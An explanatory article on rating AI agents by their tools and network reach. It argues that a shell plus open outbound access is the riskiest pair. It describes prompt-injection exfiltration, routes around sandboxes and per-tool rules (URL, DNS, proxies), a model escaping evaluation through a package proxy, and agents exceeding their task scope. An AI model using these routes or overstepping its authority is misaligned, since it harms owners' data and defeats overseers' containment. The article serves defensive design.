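# Grading AI agents by their tools and network access, and the danger of combining a shell with outbound connections

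## What a capability grade measures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests. Companies use agents to fix bugs, sort email and answer support tickets, which requires giving them access to resources such as files, a mailbox, a command line or a network connection. A capability grade rates that access, regardless of the model's skill. It is low, medium or high depending on whether the agent can run arbitrary programs and where it can send data. The three grades are a working rule, not a published standard, and several related schemes use "capability" to mean something else.

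Take a coding agent that fixes bugs in a company's code repository. It has four tools, which are operations it can request: reading files, editing files, running the project's tests and fetching web pages.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It notes that the harness has to check and dispatch any action the model proposes before the action is executed, and can reject it.

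Suppose customers complain that their invoices carry the wrong date. The harness sends the model the bug report and a description of each tool. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the invoice code and its test file, and the harness returns both. The code depends on an outside date library, so the model requests the library's documentation page, and the harness fetches it. Next, the model requests an edit, the harness writes the change to disk, and a second run of the tests passes. The model then reports the fix in a sentence with no tool request, so the loop ends. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, documents a similar repair that takes four passes through the loop, three with tool requests and a last one with only text.

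Everything the tools return is added to the model's context window, the text from which it produces its next reply. The company's instructions, the source code and the documentation page from a stranger's website all end up there together. A refused request also comes back as text. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so blocking one tool may only lead the agent to try another.

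A shell is the command-line program that takes written commands and runs other programs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what a shell gives an agent: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An outbound connection is a link that a program opens from its own machine to an address elsewhere, to fetch or send something. A network policy is the set of rules that determines which outside addresses the agent's programs may contact. A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove to another system on whose behalf it is acting.

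A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and addresses that a process can use. Telling an agent in its instructions to stay out of a folder does not create a sandbox, because the model can still request the folder and the harness will open it.

### Skill, autonomy, trust and risk

A capability grade depends on an agent's tools and network access, so the same model, with the same skill, can grade low in one installation and high in another. Suppose the model answers staff questions on a machine with no outbound connections, and its only tool reads a folder of product manuals. This agent grades low because it can't run a program or send data to an outside address. The same model grades high when it has a shell on a developer's laptop with unrestricted internet access, because it can then do both.

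A capability grade measures the tools and network access an agent has, so removing its shell lowers the grade. Much of the literature uses "capability" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, uses the word for how well an agent performs on tests. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, ranks "autonomous capability" on five levels, from a model that returns results when called to a system that could run an entire operation by itself. These levels describe inherent technical ability, so a company policy that restricts an agent does not change its level.

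Two agents with the same grade can differ a good deal in practice, because the grade leaves out skill. A stronger model can do more with the same shell, and it may also be harder to fool. The main reason to leave skill out is that the grade then stays valid longer. Zheng and colleagues warn that levels tied to particular model capabilities or benchmarks go out of date as techniques change. In Anthropic's toolkit, a single setting determines which model runs the agent, and a grade based on skill would need revision each time that model was upgraded.

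Autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision and measures it by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who mostly watches. The paper separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools. In its example, an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web, and that runs continuously in the background unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy. The capability grade depends on the tools, so the calculator agent grades low, and an agent with a shell and open internet access grades high even if a person must approve every command.

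Approval reduces risk, though people tire of it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which gives design advice to agent developers, notes that a sound design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. Product settings can also blur the difference between approval and access. In Anthropic's toolkit, the "allowed tools" setting lists the tools that run without approval, but tools missing from the list remain available to the agent. A reviewer who mistook this list for a full list of the agent's tools would underestimate what the agent can do.

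Trust is a belief about what an agent will do. A clean record or a reputable vendor can strengthen that belief, but neither changes what the agent could do if the belief is wrong. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, likens an agent that drifts from its owner's intent to an insider attack, in which the attacker already has legitimate access. Organisations express trust through what they authorise. Zheng and colleagues rate authorisation separately from ability, and describe a data engineering agent that scored high on ability but that their company deliberately held to a lower level of permitted autonomy.

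Risk is the widest of these ideas, since it covers how likely harm is in a given deployment and how bad it would be. Clinton's team asks four questions about a proposed agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how far the damage could spread, and whether staff could see it happening. A capability grade answers part of the second question. An agent with a shell and open internet access gets a high grade whether it runs on an empty test machine or next to a customer database, though the second deployment is riskier. Private data and untrusted text also affect risk, and Meta's rule counts both alongside the power to act.

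### How an agent with legitimate access does harm

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It is possible because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model through the same context window, and the model does not reliably keep them apart. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message containing instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the sender. The assistant can read the inbox and send mail, so it complies. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. An attacker can reach the coding agent through the documentation page, because anyone who can edit that page can put instructions in front of the model. In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Clinton wrote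 in July 2026 that attack success rates keep falling but are not zero.

An agent can do damage by mistake, without any attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security weaknesses, includes harmless but badly written prompts and poorly performing models among the common triggers. The coding agent might mistake a folder of reference invoices for leftover files and overwrite them. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that kind of mistake is easy to undo. According to Anthropic's guide, no such snapshot is possible for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, so the same error can do far more harm once the agent can act outside its own machine.

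An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing its task. NIST's notice includes uncompromised models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives, and NIST elsewhere describes the danger as harm to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Clinton gives a mild but unusually clear example of an agent that Anthropic had built to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, use the company's Slack channels and draft a document for the post-incident review. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before the responsible engineer had arrived, which completed its assigned work. It then messaged a second agent on Slack that had access to the code and asked for a fix. The second agent prepared the change, and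 a human reviewed it before it went into production.

Nothing bad happened, and Anthropic has since made this kind of exchange a regular part of its incident response. This is a single episode reported by the company that makes the model, but it is useful evidence about skill, because the new model did something the old one had not done with the same access. Clinton concludes that limits should be set on access and actions rather than based on guesses about what the current model can do. Grading by access can still underestimate the risk, because an agent that can post to Slack can also get code written if another agent reads its messages. The original review had put the worst outcome at some mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel, but with the second agent involved, the worst outcome became a code change that contained a production log line.

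### Why access covers every cause

Predicting whether an agent will be hijacked, make a mistake or overreach takes different information in each case. Forecasting a hijacking requires knowing who is attacking and how well the model resists. Mistakes depend on the model and the quality of its instructions, and overreach depends on dispositions that may appear only after an upgrade, as they did at Anthropic. But all three affect outside systems through tool requests that the harness executes. If no available tool can send data to an outside address, the agent cannot send it there, whatever produced the request. OWASP's definition of excessive agency likewise covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The same limit applies to models with planted backdoors or poisoned training data, which NIST's notice also lists.

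The grade therefore sets an upper limit on one kind of harm, but doesn't estimate how often anything will go wrong. The limit holds only as long as the harness and the sandbox work as intended. It also doesn't cover harm that occurs when a person acts on the agent's answers. The agent that answers questions from product manuals can give bad advice despite its low grade, and someone may act on it. Zheng and colleagues make this point about systems that only advise, whose errors can degrade human decisions without the system ever taking an action.

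### Least privilege and an older "capability"

The reasoning is much older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their first reason was to limit the damage from accident or error. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. NIST's notice lists the principle among the mitigations that organisations already apply to agents, and Clinton restates it as "least agency", the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

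*Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing "capability" as a computing term in 1966, in their design for the supervisor of a hypothetical operating system that would run several programs at once. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability in this sense as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that whoever presents it is authorised to use the object named on it. A program may hold many of these tickets. A capability grade instead describes an agent as a whole, by whether it can run arbitrary programs and where it can send data, and doesn't give the agent any rights.

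## Listing an agent's tools and finding its real network reach

A settings page doesn't reliably show whether an agent can run arbitrary programs or where it can send data, because products add tools by default and often apply their network rules to only some tools. Grading an agent therefore starts with a four-step inventory.

1. List the tools that the agent's owner has declared.
2. Add the tools that come from product defaults, plugins and connected services.
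3. Mark each tool that amounts to command execution, the ability to run arbitrary programs.
4. Find every route by which data can leave, through a tool or through a program the agent runs.

The fourth step is to classify the agent's network reach as none, limited or open. Reach is limited if the agent can send data only to listed destinations, and none of them forwards requests elsewhere or lets outsiders collect the data it receives.

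### Declared and inherited tools

For the coding agent, the first step gives the four tools its owner chose. The second step can make the list much longer. According to Anthropic, the set of tools in Claude Code depends on the provider, the platform and the settings. It can also differ between sessions, because on some company accounts the web-fetching tool stays off until the organisation's policy has loaded. Plugins add more tools, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Any helper agents that the main agent starts also have tools.

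A reviewer should take the tool list from the harness where possible. Claude Code users can ask the model which tools it has, but Anthropic describes the answer as a conversational summary and provides a separate command for the exact names of MCP tools. A log of what the harness sends to the model is better evidence, because the harness has to describe a tool before the model can request it.

Some tools will still be poorly understood. Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, keeps a register of what each tool can do. It treats any unregistered tool as able to read private data, take in untrusted text and communicate externally, according to its *Lethal-trifecta security model*. The same rule suits an inventory done by hand. A plugin that nobody can explain counts as command execution with unrestricted network access until someone finds out what it does.

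### Tools that amount to command execution

A shell is the obvious case, though it may go by another name. Claude Code can run commands through tools called Bash, PowerShell and Monitor. On macOS and Linux, it has no dedicated file-search tools by default and searches through the shell instead, so if an agent's owner describes it as "searching the code", it may well have a shell.

The coding agent has no tool called a shell, but it can still execute commands, because a test is a program and the agent can both edit and run the project's tests. To check the invoice fix, the agent might add a test that builds an invoice and compares the date. With the same two tools, it could write and run a test that starts another program or reads any file the test process can access. This is possible even if the harness always issues the same command to run the tests. Locking the test folder would not prevent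 it, because the tests call the invoice code, which the agent can also edit.

Build scripts work the same way. Package installers add a further problem because installing a package can run its author's code. GitLab, which makes software development tools, describes such an attack in a proposal for network controls. The attacker publishes a malicious package and uses prompt injection to make an agent install and run it. Each command looks legitimate in the log. An agent that is allowed to install dependencies can, in effect, run code from any package the installer can fetch.

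Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a newer version of the tool in which the model can write and run a program that filters a page before the text enters the context window. This filtering works only if the developer has also enabled a code execution tool, so a reviewer who sees it in use should look for that second tool.

An agent that can only edit files can still get code to run if another program later runs a file it edited. Git, the version control system that most developers use, runs scripts called hooks at set moments, such as just before it records a change. Shells run a configuration file when they start. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that write access to such files can lead to code execution under another user's or program's permissions. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a shared repository's hooks, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes git's whole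 folder read-only by default. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, says that blocking writes to configuration files is mandatory, wherever the files are.

Bernstein attaches no warning to its file-writing tool. Its labels track data theft, which partly explains the missing warning, but its own definition of external communication includes writing a file outside the workspace. A reviewer who copied its labels into an inventory would miss command execution through file writes.

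The program that runs an edited file also matters, because it may have a different network policy from the agent's. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent starts work, and the agent itself is offline by default. GitHub likewise exempts setup steps from the firewall around Copilot, its coding agent. If an agent can edit a file that a setup step uses, the agent's code could run in a later session with network access that the agent never had.

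### Routes by which data can leave

Suppose the company blocks network access for the coding agent's test process, so code in a test can no longer open a connection. The agent can still request web pages, because the harness fetches them from outside the sandbox. Each fetch sends the page's address to the website, and whoever runs the website can read it. That address can contain text from the repository, so a tool that seems only to read can also send data out.

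Several products apply their network controls to only some tools or agents. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't apply to the fetch tool, but a rule that lets the fetch tool visit a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed commands. On Anthropic's developer platform, Anthropic's servers fetch the page, so an agent can still contact websites even if its container (an isolated environment for running programs) has no network connection. GitHub's firewall covers processes that Copilot starts through its shell, but not MCP servers, the programs that supply MCP tools. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, the company's network lists apply to automated jobs on its runners, but not to its agents in a developer's editor or to its chat assistant.

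OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate setting for web search in Codex. By default, search results come from an index that OpenAI maintains, so Codex sends no request to the listed websites when it searches. Live search, which is the default in full-access mode, removes that protection.

Some fetch tools restrict the addresses they accept. Anthropic's developer tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result, so the model can't compose an address to carry data out. Anthropic still warns that some risk remains. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had admired this design, reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in it that could let Claude's chat assistant leak private data. A fetch tool restricted this way is harder to abuse, but its reach is still open unless it also has a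 list of permitted domains.

Data can also leave through tools that publish or send content. A coding agent may be able to upload ("push") changes to a code host such as GitHub, or comment on a bug report. Other agents can send email or chat messages. Bernstein labels ten of its sixteen general-purpose tools as external communication, including those that only read a bug report from GitHub. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter in a guide to coding agents, also lists the agent's replies as a way for data to leave, since opening a link in a reply can send data out.

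An agent whose connections are blocked can still send data out through name lookups if the policy allows lookups for any name. Before a program can connect to a website by name, it asks a name server for the numerical address. Name servers pass the request along until it reaches one that answers for the domain, and the domain's owner may run that server. The owner can then see the requested name, part of which can be data. OpenAI addresses a related problem, in which a hostile domain changes the address it gives out. Codex checks the address before allowing a connection, and OpenAI advises users who expect hostile name servers to enforce network limits at a lower layer as well.

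The last route is a service that forwards requests. An agent that can contact only one internal server can still reach the internet if that server fetches pages for it. Services on the same machine can also extend an agent's reach. In Anthropic's example, a sandboxed program with access to the control channel for Docker, which runs containers, effectively has access to the whole host machine.

### Kinds of network policy

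A closed policy blocks every outside address, and an open policy permits them all. An allowlist permits only the addresses it names, while a blocklist permits all except those it names. The inventory counts a blocklist as open, because an attacker needs only one address that isn't on it. In Codex, a "*" rule permits any public host that no other rule denies. OpenAI tells users to treat that rule as broad network access, no matter how many hosts other rules deny.

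Real policies often mix these kinds. OpenAI's internal policy for Codex permits the company's own domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, which may come from a second agent that reviews requests (OpenAI, 2026). Approval does not change a capability grade, so a domain that needs approval counts as reachable, and this policy gives open reach. That grade is harsh for a careful policy, which is certainly less risky than no policy. Claude Code's sandbox also asks the user about each new domain by default, but administrators can have it block unlisted domains instead, and those domains then no longer count as reachable.

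Network restrictions listed in a settings file may have no effect. Codex enforces its domain rules through a proxy, an intermediary that all traffic has to pass through. If commands have network access while the proxy is off, they can contact any address. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* similarly warns that no network restrictions apply if a custom installation lacks the sandbox software.

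The list may also contain more domains than it appears to. GitLab's sandbox permits a few domains that administrators cannot remove, including the customer's own GitLab site (gitlab.com for users of the public service). The "common dependencies" preset in the cloud version of Codex contains about seventy domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org.

### OpenAI's hosted shell

OpenAI's *Shell* documents a tool that lets a model run commands in a container on OpenAI's machines. The container has no outbound access by default. To enable it, an administrator must first set an allowlist of domains for the whole organisation. The developer's software must then include a network policy with its own list of domains when it requests a container. This list can be narrower than the organisation's, but the request fails if it includes a domain the organisation has not allowed.

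Suppose the organisation allows pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and github.com. A request without a network policy still produces a container with no outbound access. A request that lists the first two domains produces a shell that can contact only those two. If the developer adds npmjs.org, which the organisation doesn't allow, the request fails.

An agent's network reach therefore depends on the access its software requests. If developers can change that request without a review, the reviewer should treat the organisation's list as the agent's reach, because no request can obtain more than that list allows.

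For Copilot, GitHub adds a repository's list of permitted domains to the organisation's, so by default a repository's administrator can permit domains that the organisation never listed. Organisations can turn off these additions. Where they haven't, a reviewer who reads only the organisation's settings will see the minimum set of domains Copilot is permitted to reach, whereas OpenAI's organisation settings show the maximum for its shell.

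### The test for limited reach

An allowlist limits an agent's reach only if, for every destination on it, outsiders cannot collect what the agent sends there and the destination cannot contact others on the agent's behalf. Both conditions follow from OpenAI's advice to developers to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data, and to be cautious with services that pass requests on to others.

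OpenAI's documentation includes a sample request that permits the three domains above. The agent's task is to install two Python packages, fetch some release pages and write a digest of them.

The address files.pythonhosted.org serves package files for download. It passes because an outsider can't use it to pick up what an agent sends, and it doesn't fetch other sites on request. The address pypi.org is the public index of Python packages. Anyone with an account can publish a package for others to download, but publishing goes through a separate address, upload.pypi.org, so pypi.org passes if the list matches only exact names. GitHub's firewall also admits the subdomains of any domain entry, so pypi.org fails there.

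The third domain, github.com, fails the first question. Anyone can open an account there, and much of what users post is public, so an agent that pushes code or leaves a comment can put private data where a stranger can read it. Taking away the agent's GitHub credential does not prevent this, because the text that hijacks the agent can include a credential for the attacker's account. GitHub also fails the second question, because it runs automated jobs for its users that can contact other sites.

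OpenAI's sample task only needs to read release pages, but an allowlist entry for a whole domain does not distinguish reading from posting. Anthropic and Docker both name github.com as a possible exfiltration route, but Docker's *Policies* still includes it in a suggested rule for installing packages, with a warning below about content from users. Developers have good reasons to list github.com, which is probably why the problem is so common.

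A single failing entry makes the reach open. The sample agent would have limited reach if it could connect only to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, matched exactly, but github.com makes its reach open. Finer rules can help. GitHub's firewall accepts entries for a single path on a site, and the cloud version of Codex can restrict requests to the methods that normally only retrieve data. Restricting methods blocks the ordinary ways of posting to a code host. It does much less against a site that an attacker runs, because even a retrieval request sends the site the requested address, which can contain data the agent has read. A destination can also pass both questions and still return something harmful, such as a malicious package, because the test covers only the data that leaves.

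### Services that an agent can take over

The two questions assume that a listed service behaves as its owner intended. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that this assumption is too generous, because an agent that takes over a service on its allowlist can reach everything that service can contact. GitLab was responding to an incident in July 2026, in which an OpenAI model under evaluation got out through a package proxy on its allowlist and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A package proxy is a server that downloads packages from public registries for machines without internet access, such as the model's sandbox.

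Asking what an agent would gain by taking over a service is more useful than checking the service for published weaknesses, which would have missed the flaws in this case because they were unknown beforehand. Any service may have an undiscovered flaw, but if that possibility alone counted as open reach, no allowlist would give limited reach. GitLab recommends restricting the proxy's own connections to the registries it serves. An agent that controlled the proxy could then contact only those registries, and the reviewer can ask the two questions about each one. If the proxy can contact the whole internet, the inventory should record open reach.

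This works for services that the company runs. A reviewer cannot inspect the outbound rules of an outside service such as PyPI, and so must partly trust its operator to limit what an agent can reach through it. GitLab also advises caution with internal services, treating any that an untrusted program can reach as if it faced the internet.

### The coding agent's inventory

The company runs the coding agent's tests in a sandbox that blocks all outbound connections and name lookups. The harness runs the other three tools outside the sandbox. It blocks edits outside the repository or inside git's own folder, but allows fetching any public web page. After a developer accepts a change, a build server runs the tests again, also without outbound access. The reviewer finds no plugins, helper agents or extra default tools.

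The agent can combine its tools. Whatever a test prints goes back into the context window, and the model can put that text into the address of the next page it requests. So the agent as a whole has the same network reach as its least restricted tool, even though the tool that runs programs has no network connection.

| Tool | Where it runs | Command execution | Network reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Harness | No | None |
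| Edit files | Harness | Yes, because the test process and the build server run the edited files | None |
| Run tests | Sandbox with its network closed | Yes, because the agent can edit the tests and the code they call | None |
| Fetch web pages | Harness, outside the sandbox | No | Open: any public website |
| Defaults, plugins and helper agents | None found | None found | None found |
| **Whole agent** | | **Yes** | **Open** |

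## Why a shell with open outbound access is the most dangerous pair

The coding agent can run arbitrary programs through its tests and send data to any public website through its fetch tool. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, treats the abuse of execution and the loss of data over the network as separate risk domains. Each ability is a risk by itself, but some harms are possible only when an agent has both. The argument below about a shell also applies to other forms of command execution.

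An agent on a developer's laptop could come in four versions. The laptop holds the invoice code, a folder of customer invoices outside the repository, and the developer's saved logins. All four can read files in the repository. The first can do nothing else, the second can also fetch any web page, the third has a shell but no outbound connections, and the fourth has a shell with unrestricted internet access. No sandbox limits which files the shells can open.

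| | No outbound access | Open outbound access |
|---|---|---|
| **No shell** | It can give the developer false answers. The harm stops there unless the developer acts on them. | It can send out anything in the repository. The harm stops at those files and whatever any keys in them unlock. |
| **Shell** | It can read, change or delete every file open to the developer's account, and overload the laptop. The harm stops at the laptop unless something else later runs or copies a file it changed. | It can do all of this, and also upload what it finds, install new software, take orders from outside and log in to other systems. The harm stops only where another system blocks it. |

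A new ability doesn't remove any action the agent already had. If H is the set of harms an agent can cause, then:

H(shell only) ∪ H(network only) ⊂ H(both)

An agent with both a shell and open outbound access can cause every harm that is possible with either one alone, and some others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) states a similar rule, that taking a capability away from an agent cannot enlarge what it can reach. This rule holds only if something independent of the model enforces the removal.

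### Agents with one ability or neither

The agent with neither ability produces only text. A planted comment in the repository might make it blame the wrong function for the date error, and the developer might then ship a bad fix. Matsuoka likewise finds that the remaining dangers of a local model that can only chat are manipulated text and disclosure through the user.

The agent with a fetch tool can leak data without the developer's help. It might mistakenly put a customer's name from a test file into the address of a page it looks up. If a stranger's instructions have hijacked it, it can send out the repository piece by piece in page addresses. It can't open the invoices folder or the saved logins, because its reading tool works only inside the repository. It can fetch the text of a malicious program, but it has no tool to run it.

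With a shell and no network access, the agent can search the whole laptop. A mistaken agent might delete the customer invoices while clearing out test files. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, describes a chain of commands that saturated a machine's resources. A hijacked agent could find every saved login on the laptop but would have no direct way to send one to the attacker.

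Matsuoka's version of this third agent is milder. It runs in a sandbox, cannot alter its own startup configuration and has a snapshot to go back to, so the worst outcome is destruction inside a disposable workspace that someone then restores. A developer's laptop may have none of these protections. The lack of a network would still limit where the harm spreads, but it wouldn't limit how much of the laptop's data the agent could destroy.

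### What a shell adds

A reviewer can describe everything a fetch tool does in one sentence, but can't do the same for a shell. OpenAI faced this problem when it built the Windows sandbox for Codex. It considered AppContainer, a Windows feature for confining applications, and acknowledged that it would provide a real operating-system boundary. OpenAI rejected it because AppContainer suits programs with narrow, known needs, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and any other programs the agent decides it needs.

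The agent can also write its own programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that automated, test-driven development requires an agent to create code and run it to see the results. Agents also increasingly write throwaway scripts for other tasks. So even if a company approved every program installed on the laptop, the agent could still run code that nobody had approved. Judging commands one at a time doesn't solve this either, because attackers frequently split a harmful task into steps that each look benign, according to *Taming OpenClaw*.

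A shell normally runs under the account of the person who started it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent on a personal laptop can access everything its user can, including secrets and login credentials. The paper concludes that an agent's restricted purpose provides little protection, and that coding agents have the same potential for unintended actions as OpenClaw. The agent may even be able to leak the key it uses to authenticate to its model provider.

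A sandbox can narrow this access, but restricting what programs read is harder than restricting what they write. Compilers and build tools depend on files outside the repository, so Codex allows broad reads by default. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that this may leave configuration files containing API keys readable.

Some secrets are held in environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. These often include API keys and database logins. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) observes that a script can read these values without leaving any trace of file access, which makes the theft harder to detect.

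*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested how readily an agent uses this kind of access. The agent ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, and had tools to read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a build pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with them, for 80 runs in total.

In one scenario, the task needed only the file tools, but the agent exceeded its scope by using the shell in four of ten runs. Shortening the list of permitted tools reduced that to none, but the agent completed one fewer task in ten. In another scenario, secrets were stored in environment variables and leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, none leaked and the agent still completed every task.

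These are small, artificial tests of one model, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents misbehave. Goel also counts a secret as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or logs, so a leak in this experiment doesn't always mean an outsider received anything. The results do show that an agent may use a shell even when the task doesn't require one.

### What open outbound access adds

For an attacker to steal a secret through an agent, several conditions must hold together. Matsuoka writes them as a single expression, in which ∧ means "and":

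S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

S is access to a secret, and T is the trigger that sets off the malicious behaviour. A is the authority to propose or carry out an action, E is a permitted route out, and R is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. If any of these is missing, the theft fails. Matsuoka devised the expression for models with planted backdoors, but it also fits prompt injection if T stands for the arrival of the hostile text.

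A shell mostly affects S and A, since it lets the agent read more secrets and do more with them. Open outbound access supplies E and makes R easy to satisfy, because the attacker can set up a website and wait for the data. With limited reach, E can hold while R fails, because outsiders can't collect what the agent sends to the listed destinations.

Open access also exposes the coding agent to new instructions from strangers, for example in the documentation it reads. OpenAI therefore advises users of its hosted shell to take extra care before actions that change data or systems. Closing the network would not remove the danger entirely, since hostile text can also be in a bug report or a file already in the repository.

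Finally, outbound access lets an agent with a shell download almost any program, including tools that an attacker has built and tested elsewhere. Without that access, the agent has only the software already on the machine and whatever its model can write.

### Harms that need both

Suppose the fourth agent, which has both a shell and open outbound access, reads a documentation page where a stranger has planted instructions. If it follows them, it can steal data in bulk by using the shell to start a program that packs up the invoices folder and uploads it in one transfer, without the model ever reading the contents. An agent with only a fetch tool would have to copy the data through the model's context window and into URLs, which is slow and leaves a long series of odd requests.

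Such a transfer may also be hard to notice. Li et al. note that stealing a codebase uses the same network channels as the agent's legitimate work, so telling the two apart requires purpose-built monitoring. *Caging the Agents* adds that when outbound connections are unrestricted, an injected request to send database results to an outside address succeeds silently.

The agent can also install and run software that the attacker wrote, as in GitLab's example of a malicious package. This adds risk even if the model could write such software itself, because a model that would refuse to write a password-stealing program may still install a package that contains one. Once the program is running, it doesn't depend on the model, so stopping the agent's loop may not stop it.

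Such a program can give the attacker continuing control. NVIDIA names remote access as the most obvious and direct threat from an open network. An attacker has to write a planted instruction in advance, without seeing the machine it will reach, but a live connection lets them see what happened, probe the defences and choose the next step. Firewalls that block connections from outside may not prevent this, because a program on the laptop can open the connection itself and receive orders in the replies.

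Control gained during a conversation can also continue after it ends. *Caging the Agents* describes work by Shapira and colleagues, who documented agents turning conversational requests into permanent background processes and running file commands for people who were not their owners.

Harm can spread from the laptop to other systems through credentials found on it. A shell alone lets an agent read the developer's login for a cloud service, but the agent needs a network connection to log in and act there as the developer. NVIDIA describes the keys that developers use to reach other machines as a major target, and *Taming OpenClaw* calls network access an amplifier that lets an attack move between connected systems.

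An attacker who has stolen a login may need the agent's connection to use it, because many internal databases and servers accept connections only from inside the company's network, where the agent already is. If a stolen login also allows changes to the backups, the damage becomes much harder to repair. Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback may then fail or restore a compromised state.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* adds that an agent may publish packages or container images in its owner's name, or post private material on a public code host. A malicious package published this way can harm people who have no connection with the agent or its owner.

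Models seem somewhat less willing to carry out these harms than local harms. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with harmful instructions planted in skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. The measured rate stayed below 75% for exfiltration, control from outside and openly destructive commands, and was higher for tactics that involve only local files. The paper's explanation is that the tactics with lower rates use commands that look out of place in coding work. This reluctance gives some protection, but it depends on the model's behaviour and may weaken when the harmful request resembles normal work, as a package installation does.

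OpenAI and Anthropic show similar caution about the pair in their product documentation. OpenAI calls the Codex mode that removes both the file and the network boundary "danger-full-access". Anthropic tells users to skip Claude Code's permission prompts only in isolated containers or virtual machines where the agent can't cause damage.

The coding agent from the inventory can run code and fetch web pages through separate tools, and the model can pass text between them. A hijacked agent could fetch the text of a program, save it with the edit tool, run it as a test, and send out the output in the address of the next page it requests. This would let an attacker download programs, upload data and keep control, though slowly.

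The split makes some harms more difficult. Everything has to pass through the context window, so a large upload would take many requests. A program running in the tests can't open its own connection, and an outside attacker keeps control only while the agent keeps fetching pages. Stolen logins are less useful because a tool that fetches public pages can't perform most kinds of login. An attacker would prefer a shell with a direct connection, but the split only slows the attack and doesn't prevent it.

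### Why rules for individual tools stop working

Many products let an administrator set rules for each tool. A rule might stop the reading tool from opening the invoices folder, or let the fetch tool visit only the date library's website. These rules work if the agent has no other way to do the same job. A shell usually provides one, because programs started from it can also read files and contact websites.

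The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA explains that it can't monitor or control the process the command launches. The harness may detect only that the agent ran the project's tests, even though one of them opened the invoices folder. NVIDIA reports that attackers often use this kind of indirection to reach a restricted tool through an approved one.

According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, rules for the reading and editing tools operate inside Claude Code before a tool runs. The sandbox's file restrictions and list of permitted domains apply only to shell commands and the processes they start. An administrator who wants to keep the agent out of a folder therefore needs both a rule for the reading tool and a sandbox restriction, because each blocks only one of the ways the agent can open the folder.

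Rules that match the wording of a command are also easy to overestimate. An agent blocked from using one deletion command can still delete files with another program, or write a new program to do it. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, lists the belief that such a block prevents all file deletion as a common misunderstanding.

An agent with a shell can get around rules about local files even when it is offline, but it also needs a connection to get around rules about communication. Removing an email tool from an offline agent stops it from sending email. If the agent has a shell and open internet access, removing the tool changes little, because the agent may be able to send the same message with a general program. The same applies to tools for posting bug reports, publishing packages or fetching pages. A reviewer can't work out what such an agent can do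 by reading its list of tools, since the shell can stand in for most of the missing ones.

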